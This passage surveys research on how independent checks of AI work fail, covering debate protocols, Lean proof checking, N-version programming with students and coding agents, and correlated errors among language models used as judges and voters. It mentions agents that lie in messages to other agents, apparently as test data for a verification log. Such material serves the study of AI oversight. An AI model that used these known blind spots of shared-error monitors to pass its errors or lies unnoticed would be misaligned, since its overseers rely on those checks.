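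The 2025 method instead asks the opponent to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The producer must then show that one of the estimates is wrong in a particular direction, and loses if neither side can find a flaw. An honest opponent can win on average with about as much computing power as the producer. However, the method rejects true claims whose only workable arguments could fail if the probability of a subclaim changed slightly. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition, which the paper's last three authors found and corrected.

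Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning argument may exist without any debater being able to learn it. They also suspect that AI's advantage over people lies less in computing power than in having learned facts that people haven't. That fits the company purchase, where the agents differ in what they have read. Lechner and colleagues also prove that, in some problems, a learner that would make at most d mistakes during training with a perfect judge makes on the order of d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts.

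### Checking a sample

An opponent can manage with much less knowledge if a false claim would have to be false in many places. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. One debater says that two thirds of them do, and lists those papers. If in fact no more than half support the claim, at least a quarter of the listed papers don't. An opponent that checks one listed paper at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and ten such checks raise the chance to at least 94%. The opponent must be able to judge any paper it draws, but it doesn't have to know the whole literature.

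If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper could overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the debater loses. They prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box. The chance of finding a flaw also falls when each subclaim needs its own debate. If the chance is one in four at each level, a single run through three levels finds the flaw one time in 64.

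In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who questions a more capable model without understanding how it works. Their example is a conference schedule that the model says has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails that check with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and one conflict, the organizer must check 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, which is almost as many as checking them all. Each check can also wrongly reject a good schedule. If the organizer gets 1% of checks wrong and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a perfect schedule passes 95 checks only 38% of the time.

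The structure of some problems makes a single error easy to detect. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc mention Freivalds' check, which tests a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column. A wrong product fails at least half the time, wherever the error is. Their theory requires someone to establish a minimum probability of catching an error for each kind of task. Nobody has established one for contracts, where one sentence in one document can make the claim "no supplier can cancel" false.

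### Claims that carry their own proof

The strongest case against overlap comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI had written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The programs that checked the steps encode the rules of inference but nothing about prime numbers. One of them accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A producer can therefore be fully accountable to a checker that knows vastly less.

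The communities still needed experts for one task, confirming that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted that statement for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Without this step, a valid proof may prove something else. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the hundreds of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. It reports, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

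Overlap also matters among the checking programs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend running several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one won't be in the others. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to these checkers too. In 2026, AI models proved very good at finding such bugs, and the number discovered spiked. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement. Con-leche was among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

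Agents can attach evidence to everyday claims too. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, considers an agent that asks another to refund $120 and says that a person approved it. Ordinarily the second agent has no evidence of the approval beyond the first agent's claim. In Ghosh's system, a service that neither agent controls records approvals and the results of important actions in a log that it can extend but not rewrite. The first agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the second agent checks them in about a millisecond. If a claim rests only on the first agent's report, the second agent marks it as unproven.

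Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. The system rejected 626 of the lies, let 76 through marked as unproven, and accepted 10 (1.4%). In all 10, the sender cited a test that had passed, but the code had since changed and now failed. A standard protocol for messages between agents, which has no way to check such claims, accepted all 712. The 1.4% error rate applies only to lies about the kinds of events that the service is built to record, and it depends on the service being honest.

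### Claims that resist packaging

Ghosh lists several things that such records can't prove. They show that something happened, but not that it is still true. They can't show that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. They also don't show whether the sender's intentions are good.

Interpretation is a further difficulty in most of the contracts agent's work. A log can prove that the agent opened the contract with the largest customer, and an exact quotation can show what the cancellation clause says, but neither proves that a court would read the clause as the agent does. Lean can't help unless someone first translates the clause and the relevant law into formal statements, and checking the translation takes the same legal knowledge as checking the original claim.

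Claims of absence are even harder to check. If the agent reports that no other contract lets a customer cancel, it has no clause to quote. Even a complete record of it opening all 1,024 contracts would not show that it understood them, so the buyer needs someone else to read them.

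## Experiments with independently written programs

Experimenters can run two independently written programs on the same inputs, compare the outputs with the right answers and count the inputs on which both programs fail. Such a count is rarely possible for claims about contracts, because somebody would first have to determine whether each claim is correct.

In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs then run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them give. The idea came from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a part so that the working ones can outvote one that breaks. Avizienis explained that identical copies would not work for software because copying a program also copies its dormant faults. The teams therefore have to work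 separately, and the method depends on their making different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven students and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program in Pascal. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at an object on a radar screen. It takes up to 100 radar points and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson compared 241 yes-or-no outputs, most of them intermediate results, with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a test as a failure if any output differed.

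Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they equate with about twenty years of operation.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only 127 inputs.

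Students working 3,000 miles apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. The California program was right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but it would have been useless for checking the Virginia program.

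About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One of these faults concerned three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at the second point, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and zero if it lies beyond them. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. Whenever the second failed, the first did too.

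Two programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults and found that different logical errors made programs fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard to handle in several parts of the calculation. Eckhardt and Lee had described this uneven difficulty mathematically.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains why different mistakes in one condition tend to cause failures on the same inputs. The circle condition holds if any set of three points satisfies it, so a program that misjudges one set still gives the right output whenever another set satisfies the condition. The mistake shows only on the rarer inputs where no other set does, and those inputs are the same for every program. The launch program has many conditions of this kind, so Bishop suspects that it is close to a worst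 case for shared failures.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. They objected that the students had worked casually, that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow different solutions. They also pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which programmers removed 82 faults from six flight-control programs before accepting them. Only one pair of those faults was identical.

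In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults can cause coincident failures. They also defended the quality of their programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, less often than the programs in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, so they thought it left less room for diversity than their own specification did. Researchers on a NASA study, including Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures for 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's.

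One of Joseph's objections matters more for agents than it did for missile defence. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs give similar wrong outputs, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every input on which a majority failed, even if the outputs differed. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true for an interceptor, but the buyer in the company purchase can call in a person when agents contradict one another, so differing wrong answers do less harm there.

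Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this program, and that forecasts based on independence might be too optimistic. Even so, Cai, Lyu and Vouk called the matter "a debatable topic" almost twenty years later in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005).

### Several ordinary programs or one good one

Voting can help a great deal even when failures are correlated. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that in the 1986 data, a program picked at random fails on 698 of the million inputs, and three programs voting together fail on 37. The three programs together are 19 times more reliable than the single program, although independent failures would have made them more than 600 times more reliable.

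Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, used gains like this to argue that three ordinary programs were a better purchase than one excellent program for the same money, especially where failure is expensive. He judged that even the best methods of the time improved a single program by less than voting among three ordinary ones did. He expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved.

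Littlewood and colleagues simulated a better development process by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data one by one, to see how this would affect the benefit of voting. The reliability advantage of voting first fell from 19 times to 7 and later rose as high as 92. In the NASA data, voting mostly helped less as the programs became more reliable. It improved reliability 64 times under conditions where single programs failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only twice where they failed on 0.004%. We therefore can't assume that voting will be worthwhile for programs that are already good.

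In 2001, Lui Sha came to the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), he asked how best to spend a limited amount of time and money and found that one reliable version is almost always better than three. Coding agents have since removed much of the cost of writing extra versions that Sha counted, but they also make it cheaper to test a single version.

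### The same specification, given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five tools including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 produced no program to test, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since overtaken all those tested.

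| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean failures of a single program | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a voting triple | 37 | 131 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

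On average, the agents' programs failed less often than the students'. But combining three programs by vote reduced failures less for the agents, so their triples failed more often than the students' did.

One exceptionally bad agent program is responsible for much of the difference between the last two rows, which seem to show the opposite pattern. Coincident failures were ten times as common as expected among the students' programs and less than four times as common among the agents'. The bad program failed 10,469 times, more than all the other agents' programs combined, and it alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within each language, the observed number of coincidences was between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

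The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different tool or language made little difference. The failures were identical in 55% of pairs from different tools and 65% of pairs from the same tool, and in 55% of pairs in different languages and 63% of pairs in the same language.

### The wrong circle

Most of these shared failures come from one geometry problem. Three of the fifteen conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To do this, the program needs the smallest circle that contains all three points, known as the minimum enclosing circle. In two of these conditions, many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

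The smallest circle containing three points is the same as their circumcircle if the triangle they form has no angle greater than 90 degrees. In an obtuse triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The circumcircle is then larger, sometimes much larger.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but their circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that relies on the circumcircle reports that they don't. A Pascal version written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. These points pass that check because the largest distance between them is 10 and the diameter is 12, but the program goes wrong at the next step.

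The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but these two conditions are clearly worded. The agents, like the students before them, got a difficult piece of geometry wrong.

A different fault does come from the wording. The specification's glossary allows programmers to measure an angle in either direction, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. But the programs have to compare numbers to six significant digits, and very close to a threshold the two directions can give different answers. The versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle in one direction and the reference program in the other. The experiment counted each difference as a failure of the Gemini versions, although the glossary allowed both directions.

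### What the voting triples gained

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tried all 17,296 possible triples of the 48 programs, and voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple. However, 27 of the programs never failed on their own. Of the 11,844 triples that never failed, 10,296 were certain to succeed because they included at least two of these programs. Only the other 1,548 succeeded because of diversity: at least two of their members failed, but never enough of them on the same input to make the vote fail. The remaining 5,452 triples failed 416 times on average, about as often as a typical faulty program.

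The one very bad program also makes voting look more effective, because almost any two partners outvote it. Without it, single programs fail 173 times on average. No triple failed more than 419 times, which implies that the triples without this program average between 112 and 140 failures. Voting among the remaining programs therefore removes between a fifth and a third of the failures, instead of two thirds.

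Picking one good program is therefore a serious alternative to voting. A random program had a 56% chance of never failing, while a random triple had a 68% chance but took three times as much computation to run. However, it is hard to know which program to pick. All 48 programs had passed 200 tests, and a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing that many. Exposing it with 95% probability would take about 7,150 random tests, and someone would need to know the right answer to each.

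In back-to-back testing, developers run several versions of a program on the same inputs, investigate every disagreement and correct the faults they find. They can then put a single version into service. Bishop reports that this method exposed 31 of 33 faults in a set of reactor-protection programs. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority voted correctly, detected 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. Their lower detection rates may be partly because two wrong programs can outvote a right one, hiding a fault that a plain comparison would have shown.

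### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

The launch program is a single problem, and each combination of model and language attempted it only once. Nogueira and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times each, for a total of about 200,000 programs. One prompt was a plain instruction, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

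Voting raised reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. A program or group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts of fully and partly correct programs, which imply about 0.68, unless averaging over the problems makes an unusually large difference.

A small rise in reliability from voting could mean that the programs fail together or that they leave little to improve. Redundancy effectiveness distinguishes these cases by dividing the actual gain by the gain expected if failures were independent. Suppose three programs each fail 3 of 30 tests. None passes every test, so their average reliability is zero. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would be correct on any one test with probability 0.972 and on all 30 with probability 0.972³⁰, or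 about 0.43. If voting makes only 19% of such groups correct on every test, redundancy effectiveness is 0.19 / 0.43, or about 0.44.

Nogueira and colleagues found the same figure for groups of five programs, and 0.43 for groups of three. Much as in the common-shock model, adding programs did not recover a larger share of the possible gain. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness was only 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five.

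Single-model groups nevertheless had higher reliability, 0.94 against 0.91 for mixed groups of five. This is because strong models had more programs left after the weak ones were discarded, so they supplied most of the single-model groups. The best single model, GPT-OSS, was reliable 98% of the time alone, and no combination beat it. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. Mixing models for diversity may therefore produce a less reliable system than using the best model alone.

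### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Effectiveness for groups of three was 0.44 when the models differed and 0.27 when they were the same. Mixing languages raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, while mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44.

The reason may be that each model has its own habitual way of solving a problem, which different instructions hardly change. On a scale from 0 to 1, two C++ programs had an average similarity of 0.76 when the same model wrote them and 0.55 when different models did. Using different prompts lowered the similarity by only 0.02 or 0.03, even though one prompt explicitly asked for something unusual.

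Writing a program in a different language changes how it expresses a method more than it changes the method, so wrongly using a circumcircle is as much an error in Rust as in Pascal. Similarly, on a contest problem that has a direct formula, many programs looped through the steps one at a time and ran out of time on large inputs. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest models.

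Programs that fail different tests can also share the same underlying mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected 34 partly correct programs for a puzzle about which values on a grid are connected, and found 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most came from the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two programs with this mistake may disagree often enough to signal a problem, but neither is likely to be right about a difficult layout.

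Combining programs from different models does not guarantee better results. The pair of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest effectiveness for three programs, at 0.59. Weaker models tended to resemble one another, and groups of five programs from one weak pair did worse than the individual programs. Most of the twelve models were small or old, so the exact values may not apply to current models.

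### Edge cases

Programs failed together most on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted list. These are also the inputs where a second program would be most useful. Nogueira and colleagues score each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its number of shared failures lies above the number expected if the programs failed independently. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

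Part of that rise occurs because the highest possible score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. Two programs with identical failures would score 3 on ten tests and about 4.5 on 21. The average scores are about 0.68 of the maximum for ordinary tests and 0.76 for edge cases, so the edge cases look only slightly worse. For a designer, the strong correlation on both kinds of test matters more than the difference between them.

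The gap between programs from the same model and programs from different models also widened on edge cases, especially for strong models. Strong models avoid simple errors, but copies of the same model are likely to repeat the few difficult ones that remain.

### When the specification is wrong

Students on opposite sides of a continent and models from competing companies worked separately, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Working separately keeps one programmer's mistake from spreading to another, but it doesn't prevent failures that arise because a problem is hard for everyone or that come from the specification they share.

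Faults in the specification are hard to remove. Bishop describes an experiment with three versions of a reactor-protection program in which the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The programmers had caught most of their own errors by then, but they had no way of noticing when they had correctly implemented a mistaken specification.

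Independently written programs can expose a vague specification. In another experiment, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection programs, and the only remaining faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of the seven faults each appeared in just one program because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently, so comparing the programs revealed them. When a requirement is clear but wrong, every competent programmer implements it and the programs agree, which Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification".

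The buyer's agents face the same danger. Suppose the lead agent asks several of them to list every contract that the other party may cancel if ownership changes. Other contracts may let a supplier double its prices after such a change, which could cost the buyer just as much. Agents that followed the request carefully would all leave those contracts out, even if they ran on five different models.

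Bishop's remedy is to vary the task as well as the worker, as nuclear plants do by having both shutdown rods and borated water to stop a reaction. The buyer could ask one agent to list the cancellation clauses and another to start from the accounts and identify what could make the company less profitable after the sale. The second agent might find the price clauses. But the agents answer different questions, so a vote can't combine their reports, and someone who understands both has to work out whether they conflict.

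## Measurements of shared errors among language models

Researchers can count shared errors among language models by giving them all the same test, much as Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs on the same inputs. If the test is multiple-choice, researchers can also check whether models that missed the same question chose the same wrong answer.

### Shared errors and shared success

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer, but this mostly reflects how often both are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) grouped 15 models this way and found that the strongest ones formed a tight cluster. If errors were independent, the top two models, which answered 90.5% and 86.9% of the four-option questions correctly, would still agree on about 79% of them, while the two weakest, which answered 58.4% and 57.7% correctly, would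 agree on about 40%. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that strong models make the same mistakes.

One way to measure shared errors is to take the questions that both models get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong option. If each chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. It doesn't show how often both models are wrong, and it is useless for yes-or-no claims because two wrong answers always match.

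Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead compare the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

CAPA, or "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected if they were independent. Observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked options with the probabilities it assigns to them. Expected agreement is the sum of two probabilities. If a and b are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right option, independent models are both right with probability a × b, and they choose the same wrong option with probability (1 − a) × (1 − b) divided by the number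 of wrong options. CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, positive if they agree more and negative if less.

An older measure, error consistency, makes a similar correction but records only whether each answer is right. Two models that always give different wrong answers would get its highest score, whereas CAPA would count those answers as disagreement.

In the company purchase, the two readers with 46 joint errors agree on 892 of the 1,000 claims, while independent readers would agree on 820. If each reader assigns probability 1 to its answers, CAPA is (892 − 820)/(1,000 − 820) = 0.4, the same as the correlation between their errors.

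A faulty answer key distorts both measures, because two models that give the correct answer then appear to share an error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) suspects that the answer key is wrong for a minority of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version GPT-4.1-mini avoid option D, whatever it contains. Two models with that bias would share errors that are unrelated to science and might not carry over to reading contracts.

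### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues analysed language models' answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. They used regression to estimate how much a shared developer, a shared architecture and higher accuracy each add to the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
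|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no consistent data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

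Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM made matching errors more often than chance would predict. Choosing a checker from another developer reduces shared errors, but on HELM accuracy affects them about six times as much.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% would have got none. Applying to 20 firms therefore gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances of an interview, though some of those left out may have been unsuitable.

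Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

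### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues tested their models, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions that law students and lawyers had written and experts had reviewed. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not report a chance level. Chance would be 33% if the figure measures agreement between pairs of failing models, but higher if it measures the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option.

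A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, or 19 more questions. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models can collectively answer nearly all the questions, but that shared errors prevent a vote from selecting the right answers.

The figures support only part of this conclusion. Fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% is not evidence of collective knowledge. The evidence for shared errors is better, because a vote among 15 models with these accuracies would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average of 74.6%, so it would have been a reasonable choice for a buyer who didn't know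 which model was best.

Flaws in the test also caused some of the shared failures. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models hadn't received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Whether better models share more errors

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA rose with accuracy on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. It is less clear whether the trend extends to writing code. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models differ more in how they fail than programs from one model do, but this finding concerns the variety of models rather than their capability.

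Results for code are also hard to compare with those from multiple-choice tests, because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that both fail give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests more often than independent programs would, even if their outputs differ. Two strong models might rarely fail together but still choose the same wrong answer when they do.

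The tasks also differ in the kinds of errors they allow. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and its writer usually makes some of them tempting. Models that know enough to reject the absurd options may still choose a tempting one, so better knowledge can make their remaining errors more alike. A program can go wrong in many more ways, although weak models may still produce similar errors if they make the same elementary mistakes.

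Faulty answer keys could also make models' wrong answers match more often as accuracy rises. Suppose a test has 20 questions with a faulty key, and every model gives the true answer to them and is marked wrong. Two weak models also fail together on 300 other questions and choose the same wrong option on 40% of those, so their overall match rate is 44%. Two strong models fail together on only 30 others and also match on 40% of those, so their overall match rate is 64%. Faulty keys probably don't explain the whole trend, because such questions would count among the hardest, and Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

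Newer evidence doesn't settle whether more capable models share more errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, on 6 of 12. These numbers are too small to show a trend. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four teams of three models on medical questions, with access to retrieved documents. The team of high-capacity models had the highest rate of unanimous identical errors, 9.0 against an average of 6.5.

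More accurate models seem to make more similar errors on multiple-choice tests, but it is unsettled whether they also do so on code and other open-ended work. Even when their errors are more similar, two stronger models can share fewer errors in total. When two equally accurate models judge yes-or-no claims, the second exposes a share of the first's errors equal to (1 − correlation) × (1 − error rate). Two weak models that each err on 30% of claims, with an error correlation of 0.1, are both wrong on 111 of 1,000 claims, and the second exposes 63% of the first's errors. Two strong models that each err on 5%, with a correlation of 0.4, are both wrong on only about 22 of 1,000, although the second exposes just 57% of the first's errors.

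### Disagreement as an alarm

Using disagreement to find weak spots predates language models. In query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, researchers train several models on the same examples and then obtain the answer to a question on which the models disagree. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles, which are sets of neural networks trained from different random starting points. A wide spread in their predictions indicates uncertainty.

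An alarm of this kind has a detection rate, the share of wrong answers it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it flags. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer the same questions separately and took the most common answer. If any dissent raises the alarm, Liu's figures imply these rates:

| Test | Most common answer right | Errors detected | False alarms |
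|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 91% | 12% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning, up to ten options) | 45.8% | 74% | 26% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 95% | 73% |

The alarm works well on MATH-500, where it flags about 75 of the 500 questions and misses two of the 22 errors. On GPQA it detects nearly every error because it flags 172 of the 198 questions, so a person would have to review almost the whole test. The low accuracies on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are suspicious, though. Ding measured 63% accuracy on a sample of GPQA for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Liu's four models.

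Alarms based on disagreement between models can perform worse when the answers call for judgement. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had models from three developers grade about 1,000 short answers as acceptable or not. The GPT model graded 154 wrongly, and in 89 of those cases the other two made the same error. Disagreement would therefore have exposed the other 65 errors (42%), but it would also have flagged about 11% of the GPT model's correct grades.

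*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a way to flag likely errors from a single answer, which takes less compute than generating several. A second model processes the first model's answer, and the answer is scored by how improbable its tokens are under the second model. The paper evaluates these scores by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the second model's scores had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The first model's uncertainty is a poor guide because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

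On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the cheaper method scored 0.62, while having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing answers scored 0.90. Gorbett and Jana also describe a 2025 method by Xue and colleagues that consults a second model only when the first is uncertain. This saves money, but the second model never checks the first model's confident mistakes.

The second model doesn't have to be stronger than the first. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap between the two models made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from pairs of similarly sized models from different families. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, stronger second models did better. One pair with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, worse than chance, and Gorbett and Jana attribute this to similar gaps in knowledge. All their models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

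Disagreement between models can reveal errors even when nobody has set up a system to check for it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software project that accepted a faulty code translation. The developers discovered the fault only because they tried a second model to save money and it behaved differently.

### Unanimous errors

Comparing answers cannot reveal an error that every model makes. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a test of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models have the same problem. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA question in at least 80% of 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

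Models can also agree with one another more than with human raters. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the classification agreed by human raters. The human classification is itself an interpretation, but someone who saw only how well the models agreed with one another would have overestimated how well they agreed with the human raters.

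Liu examined the GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer and found that the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb. In one case, they reported a quantity of heat in the unit that textbooks normally use. The buyer faces a similar risk if a contract defines "change of control" unusually and every agent assumes the usual definition.

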